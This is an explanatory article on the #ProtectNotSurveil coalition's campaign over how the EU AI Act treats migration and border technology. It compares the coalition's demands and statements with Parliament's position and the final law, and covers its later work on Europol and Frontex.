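# Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's joint statements on the EU AI Act

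## The coalition, its members and EDRi's part in it

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition is a group of migrant-rights, anti-racism and digital-rights organisations, with a few academics, that campaigns against the use of surveillance technology on migrants in the European Union. It began in February 2023 as a campaign about the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the European Parliament was then amending. Its members objected that a law meant to protect people from dangerous uses of AI would do too little about how border guards, asylum offices and immigration police use AI. They use the term "people on the move" for migrants, asylum seekers, refugees and undocumented people. They concede on their campaign website, *EU #Protect Not Surveil*, that the term is imperfect, since some of these people have lived in the EU for a long time.

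European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of NGOs, experts and academics, was central to this work before the coalition had a name. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal is a policy advisor there, but according to EDRi's *Our Team* page, other colleagues handle migration. Chloé Berthélémy leads on law enforcement and migration, and Aljosa Ajanovic Andelic covers the effects of technology on migrants and asylum seekers.

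### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices, some of which have exceptions. High-risk systems are legal if the provider and the user meet duties on testing, human oversight and documentation. Annex III lists high-risk uses by area, including migration, asylum and border control. A system on neither list faces few or no obligations. Campaigners could therefore push to ban a given border technology or, failing that, to have it included in Annex III.

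Article 83 of the Commission's draft exempted AI that forms part of the EU's large IT systems, such as Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints. EDRi objected in *Civil society calls for the EU AI act to better protect people* (2022) that this would let the EU escape most scrutiny of its own migration databases.

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Parliament's committees for the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) prepared its position, which Parliament adopted in June 2023. That month, Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission began the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which they agree a final text. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024.

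### From working group to coalition

Most of the coalition's early history comes from its own organisers in *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, a friendly conversation with the European AI & Society Fund, a grant-maker, after the Act had passed. Sarah Chander, who worked at EDRi at the time and later became director of the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, recalled that EDRi began coordinating a broad alliance of civil society groups on the AI law in 2020, before the Commission had published a draft. As the alliance grew, its organisers decided that migration needed its own group, which they called "AI migration". Its members reviewed known cases of harm from AI in European migration control, then drafted amendments and lobbied for them together.

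Other documents support this outline. Computer Weekly reported at the time that EDRi coordinated the civil society letter of 30 November 2021 on the AI Act. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) lists Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, and the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) among the drafters. A migrants' organisation therefore helped draft the wider alliance's letter well before the coalition's launch.

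Chander named Petra Molnar's *Technological Testing Grounds* (2020) as the working group's starting point. The year-long study of migration technology included interviews with more than 40 refugees, asylum seekers and other people on the move, in Brussels and in Greece, and 35 meetings and interviews with NGOs, officials, companies and academics. It covered technologies including forecasts of population movements in the Mediterranean, automated decisions on immigration applications and AI "lie detectors" at borders. Molnar argued that states try out such systems on migrants because migrants have few means of redress and because governments treat migration as an emergency, which shields the experiments from scrutiny.

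Molnar's main recommendation was to abolish automated migration technologies unless and until independent human rights assessments had taken place, affected communities had been part of the discussion, and the systems strictly met fundamental-rights standards. This puts the burden of proof on the state and the developer. She wanted "red lines" for some uses, since no assessment would make them acceptable. The forty-odd interviews can show what it is like to be subjected to these systems, but not how often the systems err or how many people they affect. Molnar presented the report as only the beginning of an analysis.

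The report was a project of both Molnar and EDRi. She was a Mozilla fellow with the network, according to EDRi's *Technological testing grounds, border tech is experimenting with people's lives*. The editors included Chander and staff of Statewatch, Privacy International and Homo Digitalis, three organisations that later joined the coalition.

Caterina Rodelli of Access Now dated the first policy recommendations to the end of 2021, when the group still worked through ad hoc meetings and had no fixed set of contributors. Rodelli gave two reasons for becoming more organised. Migration turned out to be relevant throughout the law, from transparency duties to "sandboxes" (supervised environments for testing AI), so the group could not treat it as a single use case. The members also wanted to push back against policymakers, and some colleagues in their own field, who did not think migration was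 a priority.

In December 2022 EDRi, Access Now, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab published an open letter backed by 195 organisations and individuals. The Refugee Law Lab is a Canadian research and advocacy project where Molnar's report also appeared. Two months later the same four groups launched the #ProtectNotSurveil website. Access Now announced it on 9 February 2023, in a week when Parliament's negotiators were discussing what Article 5 should ban. Chander was the contact person on the launch announcement, EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2023).

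The new coalition was largely the group that had drafted the letter and its closest supporters, now under a public name. Nine organisations and three academics had supported the four drafters in December 2022, and all of them except the campaigning organisation Avaaz are on the coalition's March 2024 membership list.

### Members and signatures

That list comes at the end of the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent*, a joint statement on Parliament's final vote. It has 15 organisations and three individuals:

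- Digital-rights groups: Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Digitalcourage, EDRi, Homo Digitalis and Privacy International.
- Groups working on migration and borders: the Border Violence Monitoring Network, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab.
- Anti-racism groups: Equinox and the European Network Against Racism.
- Organisations with a wider human rights or civil liberties brief: Amnesty International, EuroMed Rights, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Statewatch.
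- Academics: Derya Ozkul, Jan Tobias Muehlberg and Niovi Vavoula.

More than 300 further supporters receive the newsletter and can back joint initiatives. At the time of the Fund's interview, a core group of four steered the coalition: Berthélémy for EDRi, Chander for Equinox, Rodelli for Access Now and Alyna Smith for PICUM. EDRi held only one of the four seats, but it had more influence on the coalition's beginnings than that suggests, because Chander had earlier spent years there.

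The members do not always sign in the same way. They described the March 2024 statement as written collectively and listed the whole membership under it. For the December 2022 open letter, they distinguished the four drafting organisations from the supporters and the much longer list of signatories. In June 2025, only 12 members signed a letter against a proposed EU law on deportations, according to Statewatch's *EU proposed deportation law fuels far right narratives and should be withdrawn*. Members also write alone. Amnesty International's *Open letter to the Rapporteurs on the EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2023) mentions the coalition, but Amnesty sent it to Parliament's lead negotiators in its own name.

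Individuals are named mainly in press releases, as the sources of quotations. A quotation from Rodelli or Berthélémy is therefore attributable to that person, and the text around it to the coalition. Working for EDRi or any other member does not by itself make someone the author of a joint statement.

### The shared analysis

Smith told the Fund she was proud that the members had taken time to agree on the problem they faced, rather than only coordinating separate lobbying efforts. Their starting point is that technology and migration policy reinforce each other. In Berthélémy's account, the EU wants to control movement and deport people quickly, so it buys profiling and tracking tools, which make a harsh system more effective. The technology industry, in this account, gets a profitable market with permissive rules, where some products don't address an existing problem.

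Chander's explanation centred on race. In her view, European institutions equate movement with criminality and treat racialised people (people whom a society marks out and treats as a separate race) as a security threat. She traced this to colonial techniques for managing populations. On this account, surveillance in policing and migration receives money and legal latitude because of how Europe sees the people under surveillance. Rodelli pointed to what she called a legal double standard between the EU's general data protection rules and the regulation linking its migration databases, which she said allows indiscriminate collection and sharing of personal data.

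This affects which remedies the coalition would accept. If the problem with a risk-scoring system were that it makes too many mistakes, better data and more testing might fix it, and the Act's high-risk duties would be the right tool. Chander expressly warned against such "technical fixes". Molnar had made a related point about which problems get a technical solution. She asked why machines are built to catch liars at the border and not to catch racist border guards, and why deportations are sped up before anyone looks for mistakes in refused asylum claims.

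The argument is strongest for systems that score individuals. EDRi called these "inherently discriminatory" in its launch post, arguing that they judge people in advance by factors outside their control. The argument is harder to apply to tools that forecast the movements of whole groups, where the harm depends on what authorities do with the forecast. For these tools, EDRi relied on evidence about pushbacks, in which officials force people back across a border without examining their claims to protection. The Border Violence Monitoring Network had collected 33 testimonies since 2017 of drones being used to locate people during pushbacks that affected an estimated 1,004 people. This is evidence of technology aiding a serious abuse, but drones don't necessarily use AI, and the figures alone don't show that forecasting software played a part.

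The members also had to persuade others in the digital-rights field, where Rodelli recalled people saying that "migration is not a digital rights issue". She named no one, and the interview does not give their reasons. They may have thought that migration was the hardest issue on which to win anything from member states. Molnar had made a similar complaint about the field in 2020, before the coalition existed, writing that it did not engage enough with migration and at best tokenised migrants and the groups working with them. Smith answered the sceptics by arguing that the migration work had strengthened the wider campaign, because biometric mass surveillance, predictive policing and national security exemptions raise the same questions inside the EU as at its borders.

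### Europol and Frontex

After the AI Act passed, the coalition's next large campaign concerned Europol, the EU's police agency. In November 2023 the Commission had proposed a regulation to strengthen Europol's role against migrant smuggling, together with a directive on the crime of helping people enter or stay without permission. The coalition published a report calling for outright rejection of the Europol proposal. *The Protect Not Surveil coalition publishes its report on the Europol Regulation*, by Homo Digitalis, summarises the report's argument that the plan would widen Europol's surveillance capacity under the pretext of fighting smugglers and that it lacked a proper impact assessment.

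Parliament's civil liberties committee nevertheless backed the regulation on 5 November 2025 by 59 votes to 10, with 4 abstentions. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *European Parliament backs Europol expansion* (2025) asked the full chamber to reverse course and noted that more than 120 organisations had called for rejection. On 25 November the chamber adopted the text by 556 votes to 74, according to the European Parliament's *Enhancing police cooperation in relation to the prevention, detection and investigation* (2025). The Council adopted it in December.

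The coalition did better on procedure. EDRi and PICUM had complained to the European Ombudsman on its behalf that the Commission had prepared both smuggling laws without assessing their impact. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, examined the complaint alongside two others, on corporate sustainability and farm policy. In all three cases, the Commission had cited urgency, which its own rules did not define, to skip impact assessments and public consultations. Anjinho found that the shortcomings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration. On the smuggling laws, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* mentions the late publication of the supporting evidence.

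Her recommendation is dated 25 November 2025, the day Parliament adopted the Europol Regulation, so it came too late to slow the law down. It also concerned only how the Commission had prepared the proposals. EDRi's *Migrant smuggling laws* carried a comment that the finding should be the "last nail in the coffin" for the legitimacy of Europol's new powers, which goes much further than Anjinho did. The Commission maintained that it had had objective reasons for urgency, but promised to record and explain future exemptions. Anjinho closed the cases on 23 June 2026. She concluded in the European Ombudsman's *Urgent decision-making procedures need further monitoring, says Ombudswoman* (2026) that the Commission's reply was constructive but too general to show whether future urgent laws would meet the standard.

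Frontex, the EU's border agency, became the coalition's other main target. When the Commission asked for views on widening the agency's mandate in 2025, six members (EDRi, Equinox, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, PICUM and the Border Violence Monitoring Network) wrote the coalition's response, *#ProtectNotSurveil answer to the European Commission's call for evidence* (2025). They opposed any loosening of the limits on Frontex's use of personal data and asked for a much smaller Frontex role in EU-funded research. Findings by the European Data Protection Supervisor supported their argument about data. It had reprimanded Frontex in January 2025, after an audit found that the agency had passed information from interviews with migrants to Europol in bulk, without checking whether each transfer was strictly necessary.

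The six went further on oversight, arguing that no governance structure could stop Frontex's violations and that new ones would only lend the agency legitimacy. This is consistent with their view that Frontex's record calls its existence into question, but it is of little use to a legislator who has already decided to keep the agency.

On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new mandate for Frontex. In EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre*, the coalition said the plan would almost double the agency's budget, to nearly €12 billion for 2028–2034, and write the contested interviews into law. It compared the result to ICE, the United States immigration enforcement agency. *The 2026 Recast Proposal for Frontex Regulation* (Salzano, 2026), a legal analysis from outside the coalition, also found that the proposal would significantly expand Frontex's powers,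 especially in deportations and cooperation with non-EU countries, and that it raises serious concerns about fundamental rights and oversight. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text.

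## What the coalition asked EU negotiators to change

The open letter of December 2022 is the fullest public statement of what the future coalition wanted from the AI Act. In its announcement, Access Now credited the letter to the four drafting groups and said 163 organisations and 29 individuals backed it. The published list now has 165 entries for organisations, at least two of them duplicates, and 30 for individuals.

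Access Now's *Joint statement*, the full text of the letter, asks EU negotiators to ban certain uses of AI in migration, lengthen the high-risk list, apply the Act to the EU's migration databases, and require transparency and oversight. It gives few examples. Most of the evidence is in *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (May 2022), a longer set of amendments that Access Now drafted with EDRi, PICUM, Statewatch and the Migration and Technology Monitor.

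### The proposed bans

The coalition's evidence was strongest on emotion recognition and "lie detectors", which are supposed to infer what people feel or intend from their face, voice or body. In iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project, an avatar questioned travellers before they reached the border. Software then used their small gestures and what they said to calculate the probability that they were lying. A second system, AVATAR, measured eye movements, pupil dilation and voice quality. The University of Arizona developed it with support from Frontex and the US Department of Homeland Security.

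The coalition argued that lie-detection tools rest on Western ideas of how an honest person behaves and would misread people from other cultures. It also cited research questioning whether emotion recognition has any scientific basis. Frontex, which had supported the AVATAR project, itself called the performance of AVATAR and similar systems "dubious" because of the risk of algorithmic bias. This evidence doesn't show how many travellers such tests have harmed. But the case for a ban doesn't depend on that number, because if a tool can't detect lies at all, the testing and documentation that the Act requires of high-risk systems won't make it work.

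The letter treated biometric categorisation, which sorts people by bodily traits, as part of the same problem. Germany's asylum office, for example, has used dialect recognition since 2017. An applicant describes a picture for two minutes in their mother tongue, and the software gives a percentage for how closely the speech matches a dialect. According to Access Now, this result sometimes decided the claim.

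Remote biometric identification compares faces in a camera feed with a watchlist. Two Italian cases supported the coalition's demand to ban it at borders and around detention sites. The interior ministry acquired a live facial recognition system called SARI Real-Time in 2017, partly to monitor people coming ashore. In 2019 the city of Como installed six facial recognition cameras near its railway station, after hundreds of people who had been stopped at the Swiss border took shelter in a city park. Italy's data protection authority found both systems unlawful.

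These cases show that authorities wanted the technology, but also that existing law could stop it. The drafters could answer that the data protection authority objected to SARI because it lacked a legal basis, which a government can supply by passing a law. An EU ban would have prevented that. The letter also claimed that scanning border areas would keep people from seeking asylum, but the Italian decisions offer no evidence on that.

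The Commission and the coalition agreed that automated risk assessment systems were dangerous, but disagreed over whether any safeguard could be enough. The Commission had already put the systems on its high-risk list. The main EU example was ETIAS, the planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa. It would compare travellers with risk profiles for irregular migration, security and public health, using data such as past rates of overstaying and refusal.

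The coalition objected to prejudging people in general. It also argued that nationality or place of residence can reveal ethnicity or religion even if the system collects no data on either, and that applicants can't contest criteria they can't see. It said that "no safeguards can mitigate" these violations.

The coalition had little evidence from systems in use. ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system, was not yet running. The coalition's main working example was a British algorithm for sorting visa applications, which the Home Office suspended in 2020 after a legal challenge, and the United Kingdom had by then left the EU. But the coalition objected to judging individuals by group at all, whatever the system's error rate. A ban on the software would not fully meet that objection, because it would leave in place visa rules that already sort people by nationality without AI.

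The case for banning forecasting tools was the weakest. The EU's asylum agency had studied a system that would predict pressure on national asylum services from past migration trends, social media, conditions at the external borders and the outcomes of asylum claims. Frontex had invited bids for a social media analysis service to help plan its joint operations. The drafters wanted to prohibit such forecasting only when authorities use it to "interdict, curtail and prevent" migration, and to classify it as high-risk in other cases, such as when it helps decide where to put reception places.

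The coalition alleged that forecasts would prompt European states, or non-EU countries acting as their gatekeepers, to stop people before they could claim asylum. Its strongest evidence concerned privacy. The European Data Protection Supervisor had warned the asylum agency that its social media monitoring put people under extra surveillance merely because they were, or might become, migrants or asylum seekers. The paper's evidence on pushbacks came from reports about border technology in general, and none of its forecasting examples involved a known pushback.

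A ban that depends on purpose would also be hard to enforce. An official can use the same prediction of arrivals on a Greek island to order blankets or to send patrol boats, and an outsider may never learn how it was used.

### High-risk systems, databases and oversight

In the letter, the coalition asked for other systems to be regulated instead of banned. It wanted systems for biometric identity checks, border surveillance and migration forecasting added to the high-risk list.

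The first covers devices such as the handheld scanners that police use to check a person's fingerprints against a database. The May 2022 paper cited British research by the Racial Justice Network and Yorkshire Resists on scanning for immigration checks. Relative to population, police had scanned 48 Arabic people and 14 Black people for every white North European. These figures are evidence of whom officers choose to stop, not of bias in the scanner, so better matching software would not change them.

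The Commission's list had no entry for border surveillance such as drones, thermal cameras and FOLDOUT, a project that combined sensors to detect people through forest cover. EDRi argued that the draft overlooked systems that neither identify individuals nor make decisions about them. It said these systems can still do harm if they help guards close off a known route and push people onto a more dangerous one.

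The May paper also called for high-risk status for tools that check the evidence in asylum claims, including software that extracts data from applicants' phones. A Berlin court had ruled in June 2021 that searching an Afghan asylum seeker's phone was unlawful.

High-risk status was a compromise for people who distrusted technical fixes. EDRi acknowledged this when it presented the letter, writing that the minimal checks in the Commission's draft could be seen as enabling these surveillance systems.

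The demand on databases concerned Article 83, which the letter called a "blanket exemption". The Commission's draft was slightly narrower. It exempted only components in service before a cut-off date, one year after the Act began to apply, and the exemption would end if a later change in the underlying EU law significantly altered a component's design or purpose. This could still have kept much of the planned profiling outside the Act, since the EU meant to introduce it within a few years. The systems had a planned capacity of more than 300 million records. According to the letter, the clause implied that the Commission thought either that its own databases could not meet the rules or that the EU should not have to answer for them.

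In its letter, the coalition asked that authorities publish a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system and register every use of AI in migration in a public EU database, with no exception for police or migration offices. It also asked that people be able to get an explanation, complain and obtain a remedy, through an organisation acting for them if necessary. Without these measures, an asylum seeker might never learn that software had played a part in a refusal. These demands drew less attention than the bans.

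### Parliament takes up part of the list

When the campaign website went live in February 2023, Access Now urged Parliament's two lead committees to adopt the bans. Rodelli warned that profiling and forecasting tools could lead to more deaths at the EU's borders. Access Now made the appeal on its own but directed readers to the coalition's site.

By April the committees were moving towards bans on some facial recognition and on predictive policing (software that predicts where crimes will occur or who will commit them). In *As AI Act vote nears*, a Euronews opinion article, Chander and Smith complained that migration was still missing. They focused on profiling tools and forecasting used for pushbacks, and asked for police scanners to be classed as high-risk. They wrote that France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden already let police fingerprint people in the street to check their immigration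 status. They called the EU's separate standard for migrants racism, but acknowledged that the Act "will not fix Europe's deeply flawed migration policies". They signed as staff of EDRi and PICUM and mentioned #ProtectNotSurveil only in passing.

The committees voted on 11 May. In PICUM's *AI Act*, PICUM and the Border Violence Monitoring Network welcomed most of the result, including the high-risk status for border surveillance. Hope Barker of the Network said that drones "are not inherently harmful" and should be used in search and rescue. This view helps explain why the campaigners had never asked for a ban on drones. Smith wanted the committees to go further on forecasting, because pushback operations often rely on forecasting tools, even ones that were not designed for that purpose.

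The full Parliament adopted the committees' text unchanged on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The table compares the letter's demands with that text, using two European Parliament sources: the amendments, published as *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), and the official summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

| Demand of December 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 |
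|---|---|
| Ban forecasting used to stop migration | Refused; migration forecasting became high-risk |
| Ban risk assessment and profiling in migration | Refused; remained high-risk |
| Ban emotion recognition and "lie detectors" | Emotion recognition banned in border management; polygraphs high-risk where the law allows them |
| Ban biometric categorisation | Accepted for sensitive traits such as ethnic origin, religion and citizenship status |
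| Ban remote biometric identification at borders and detention sites | Partly accepted; live use banned in publicly accessible spaces, with no separate rule for borders or detention |
| Add identity checks, border surveillance and forecasting to the high-risk list | Accepted |
| Apply the Act to the EU's databases | Accepted, but existing systems had four years to comply |
| Require impact assessments, registration and ways to complain | Largely accepted |

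Parliament also added tools that assess the truth of evidence in asylum and visa applications to the high-risk list, as the May 2022 paper had proposed. It accepted most of the regulation that the campaigners wanted and several bans that applied to everyone, but refused the two bans aimed specifically at migration control. In Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), Rodelli complained that Parliament had drawn "a thick line between the haves and the have nots". Amnesty International (2023) welcomed the ban on mass surveillance but criticised Parliament's treatment of migrants, refugees and asylum seekers.

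EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) reports that Dragoş Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, disagreed, arguing that the bans did protect people on the move. He had a point, since a ban on live facial recognition in public spaces protects a migrant at a railway station as much as anyone else, but it does not help someone whose visa application receives a high risk score.

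Plenary amendments to prevent what EDRi called "digital pushbacks" had failed. EDRi thought the committee text probably had gaps because it required a deal across the political spectrum, which members of all seven political groups had agreed to. The deal was fragile even on facial recognition, where the centre-right European People's Party tried at the last minute to weaken the bans. The separate votes on biometrics passed by majorities of 38 to 94.

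The four-year delay for databases was another disappointment, and Smith feared that legislators would use the time to weaken the safeguards. Access Now also worried about a new clause in Article 6 that would let companies assess whether their own systems on the high-risk list were high-risk. If a provider could decide that its border tool posed no serious risk, the longer list would protect people much less.

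### The Council's position and the letters to negotiators

The Council had adopted its position in December 2022, the same month as the open letter. Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* described the Council as wanting more secrecy about police AI and wider exemptions for law enforcement and migration. Parliament wanted the opposite, and wanted public bodies to register their high-risk systems in a public database.

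According to EDRi, several governments said they would not accept bans on biometric identification, while Austria and Germany openly disagreed with the Council's proposal for wide use of biometric surveillance.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some details out of a fully public register, because an entry showing which sensors cover which stretch of border could help smugglers avoid them. That risk is a much weaker reason to hide an asylum office's use of software to assess claims, or to keep technical details from a regulator or a court. The December 2022 letter demanded public registration without exceptions, which left little room for this distinction.

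As the trilogues began, an alliance wider than #ProtectNotSurveil and concerned with the whole Act published a series of joint texts. These are easy to mistake for #ProtectNotSurveil statements because many of the same organisations signed them. The July 2023 text, Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues*, describes itself as "a civil society statement" and mentions violations of the right to claim asylum alongside predictive policing, welfare decisions and employment. Statewatch pointed out that the secrecy of the talks made it harder for such groups to influence them.

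EDRi coordinated the September call, which Access Now published as *EU policymakers: regulate police technology!*. It asked for legal limits on the use of AI by police, migration and national security authorities. According to Statewatch, 115 associations and individuals signed it. Negotiators were due to discuss the bans the following week, and to decide a week later whether migration and security uses would count as high-risk.

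Sixty organisations signed another open letter, *AI Act negotiators must not trade away our rights*, published by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. They objected to Council proposals that would exempt police and migration authorities from transparency and accountability rules. *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act*, a letter published by the European Network Against Racism (ENAR) and dated 28 November 2023, made the same objection. Its signatories warned that secrecy would make oversight of these authorities "practically impossible" and noted that the EU's data protection bodies and the UN human rights office had also called for more regulation in these areas.

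The previous December, the campaigners had asked Parliament to add bans covering migration. Now they were mostly defending transparency rules that Parliament had already accepted, against governments that wanted to exempt police and migration authorities.

### The agreement of December 2023

After the negotiators reached a political agreement in December, Amnesty International, a member of #ProtectNotSurveil, responded in its own name with *EU: Bloc's decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act*. In it, Amnesty adviser Mher Hakobyan said the three institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance in the 27 EU Member States" and called the lack of a full ban on facial recognition a "hugely missed opportunity".

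The outcome had been announced, but the legal text was still unpublished, and whether most of the coalition's migration demands had been met depended on its wording. Campaigners could not yet check whether forecasting tools had stayed on the high-risk list, how much time the databases would have to comply, or how much information migration authorities could withhold from the public.

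## The March 2024 statement compared with the final law

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition responded to the final text of the AI Act in *A dangerous precedent* on 13 March 2024, the day Parliament approved the law. The coalition argued that the Act banned too little, left too much off the high-risk list and gave the EU's migration databases until 2030 to comply. It also accused lawmakers of creating separate, weaker rules for police, migration and security authorities, and of ignoring exports. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, according to European Sources Online.

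### The bans

The coalition wrote that the prohibitions "do not extend to the migration context". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Article 5 has no general exception for migration authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows bans on social scoring, on building facial recognition databases by scraping photos from the internet, and on using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or sexual orientation. These bans apply to asylum offices as well as private companies.

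The coalition's specific complaints were accurate, though. Article 5 doesn't ban risk assessments of travellers or forecasting used for pushbacks. The nearest ban covers predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality. It doesn't cover predicting that someone will overstay a visa, unless national law makes overstaying a crime. In its examples for migration authorities, the European Commission describes software that ranks visa applicants by overstay risk, using nationality and similar proxies. The coalition had wanted to ban very similar systems outright, but the Commission considers this software prohibited only if it amounts to social scoring over time and across contexts.

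The coalition was also right about emotion recognition. The ban covers only workplaces and education, whereas Parliament's 2023 position had included border management.

Two other bans cover less at the border than they appear to, and the coalition could have emphasised this more. The ban on live facial recognition applies to law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The Act defines law enforcement as work on criminal offences and threats to public security, and recital 19 excludes border control from publicly accessible spaces. The Commission therefore treats live face matching at border crossings as high-risk rather than banned. The ban on biometric categorisation covers race but not nationality or region of origin, so Germany's dialect recognition could continue. The Commission also classes speech analysis that suggests an asylum applicant's country of origin as high-risk.

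In January 2025, the coalition and a wider civil society alliance asked the European Commission to interpret the bans broadly in its forthcoming guidelines, including by making clear that the ban on social scoring covers existing practices in welfare and migration. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* came out on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. They left emotion recognition outside work and education to the high-risk rules. The Commission had little choice, since the Act's ban names only those two areas.

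Article 5 left more room for argument on social scoring. It prohibits scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, but also scores that lead to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. The Commission's later visa example mentions only scoring "across contexts", so a lawyer could still argue that a sufficiently arbitrary visa score is already illegal under the second ground. The Commission's guidelines would not prevent a court from agreeing, because they are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*. But a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

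### The high-risk list

The coalition wrote that the high-risk list leaves out "biometric identification systems, fingerprint scanners, or forecasting tools". Only the claim about forecasting tools is true without qualification.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists biometric identification as high-risk in two places. Point 1 covers remote biometric identification in any field. Point 7, on migration, covers AI for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons", except for verifying travel documents. A camera system that checks faces at a border against a watchlist is therefore high-risk. The coalition may have had in mind point 1's exclusion for biometric verification, a one-to-one check that someone is who they claim to be.

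A fingerprint scanner does verification if it compares a traveller's finger with the print stored in their own passport, and identification if it searches a database to find out who someone is. Point 7 appears to cover this second use if the authority is checking immigration status. The matching software must also count as AI, and a recital in the text published by the European Parliament and the Council excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If the software qualifies, the coalition seems to have won high-risk status for the police scanners it had campaigned about, although it counted them as a loss.

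The coalition clearly lost on forecasting, which Parliament had put on the high-risk list and the final text left out. The Commission's examples exclude from the high-risk category AI that anticipates migration flows from aggregate data, provided that no individual is identifiable from it, and software that flags an incoming group as a health risk and triggers quarantine for everyone in it. Annex III therefore would not require testing or documentation of such a forecast, even if a government used it to decide where to send patrol boats. The exclusion no longer applies once an authority applies the group statistics to named travellers. For example, if it feeds overstay rates by route into a second program that flags individuals, the Commission treats the combination as high-risk, even if the second program isn't AI.

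Recital 60 is the closest the EU AI Act comes to addressing pushbacks. It states that migration AI should never be used to circumvent the Refugee Convention or to infringe the principle of non-refoulement, which forbids returning people to danger. The recital helps lawyers interpret the Act, but it creates no duty of its own, and the Convention already bound the member states.

The coalition's list of failures also left out one of its clearest gains. Because point 7 includes the word "detecting", it covers much of the border surveillance the coalition had wanted regulated. The Commission's examples include towers, drones and satellite services that spot people and alert patrols, as well as ships tracking people on the high seas. They exclude systems used only for search and rescue.

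Some of the exclusions support the coalition's broader complaint that many migration systems will escape the rules. Software that flags vehicles with unusually long journeys is outside the high-risk list if its output concerns only the vehicle, even when guards routinely then check the passengers. Software that uses data from asylum applicants' phones to test their account of their route is high-risk. But extracting all the location data without ranking any of it could count as a "preparatory task", which Article 6(3) lets a provider treat as not high-risk, even though an asylum official might then use the data to doubt the same account. Under Article 6(3), however, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

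These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) and aren't settled law. The Commission put the draft out for consultation in May 2026, three months after its legal deadline, with a disclaimer that a final version would follow.

### Secrecy and the "parallel legal framework"

The coalition considered a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities to be perhaps the most harmful part of the Act. As its main evidence, it said that police and migration authorities were exempt from the public database of high-risk systems.

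Article 49, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires migration authorities and their suppliers to register in a secure, non-public section of the EU database. Only the Commission and the national authorities supervising these AI systems can see it. Under Article 74, the supervisors must be data protection authorities or bodies that meet the same conditions. A regulator can therefore find out that a border force uses a given system and investigate it, but a journalist or a lawyer preparing an asylum appeal can't look it up.

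The non-public entries also contain less information than the public ones. Suppliers don't have to describe what data the system uses or how it works, and authorities don't have to summarise their fundamental rights impact assessments. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows that suppliers leave out the instructions for use too. The need to keep information from smugglers doesn't explain why regulators should get less of it. Regulators can demand further documents, but they have less reason to do so when an entry contains little information.

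The coalition concluded that it would be "impossible" for affected people, civil society and journalists to know where authorities use AI. This is overstated, because the Act separately requires authorities to notify individuals in some cases. But the Act does make it very hard for outsiders to form a general picture of AI in migration control.

The AI Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, left the non-public section in place but shortened the entry for systems that a provider has judged not to be high-risk under Article 6(3). The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, deletes the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available. Migration entries lose only the list of countries, because they never had to include the reasons. The provider must still document its assessment and give it to a regulator on request.

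These authorities have other exceptions too. For example, two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The basic high-risk duties on risk management, data quality, testing and human oversight still apply, so "parallel legal framework" exaggerates a set of exceptions within a common framework. The coalition did limit its claim to exemption from "the most important rules and safeguards". EDRi's *The EU AI Act fails migrants and people on the move* (2024), a shorter version published the same day, dropped this qualification and wrongly described the authorities as exempt from the Act's rules and safeguards in general.

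On national security, the coalition claimed that governments could exempt "any activity they deem relevant", including in migration. The exemption in Article 2 is narrower and covers only AI used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service's own system might qualify, but a visa tool that also looks for irregular migration should not. Annex III lists assessments of a traveller's "security risk", which would make little sense if all border security were outside the Act. The EU's Court of Justice also held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that a state can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

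The practical worry is more convincing than the legal one. An authority that considers its system exempt won't register it, so the regulator may never get the chance to disagree. Statewatch's *Cop out*, an analysis of the Act's security exemptions, warned that marginalised and racialised people would suffer most from police and border AI.

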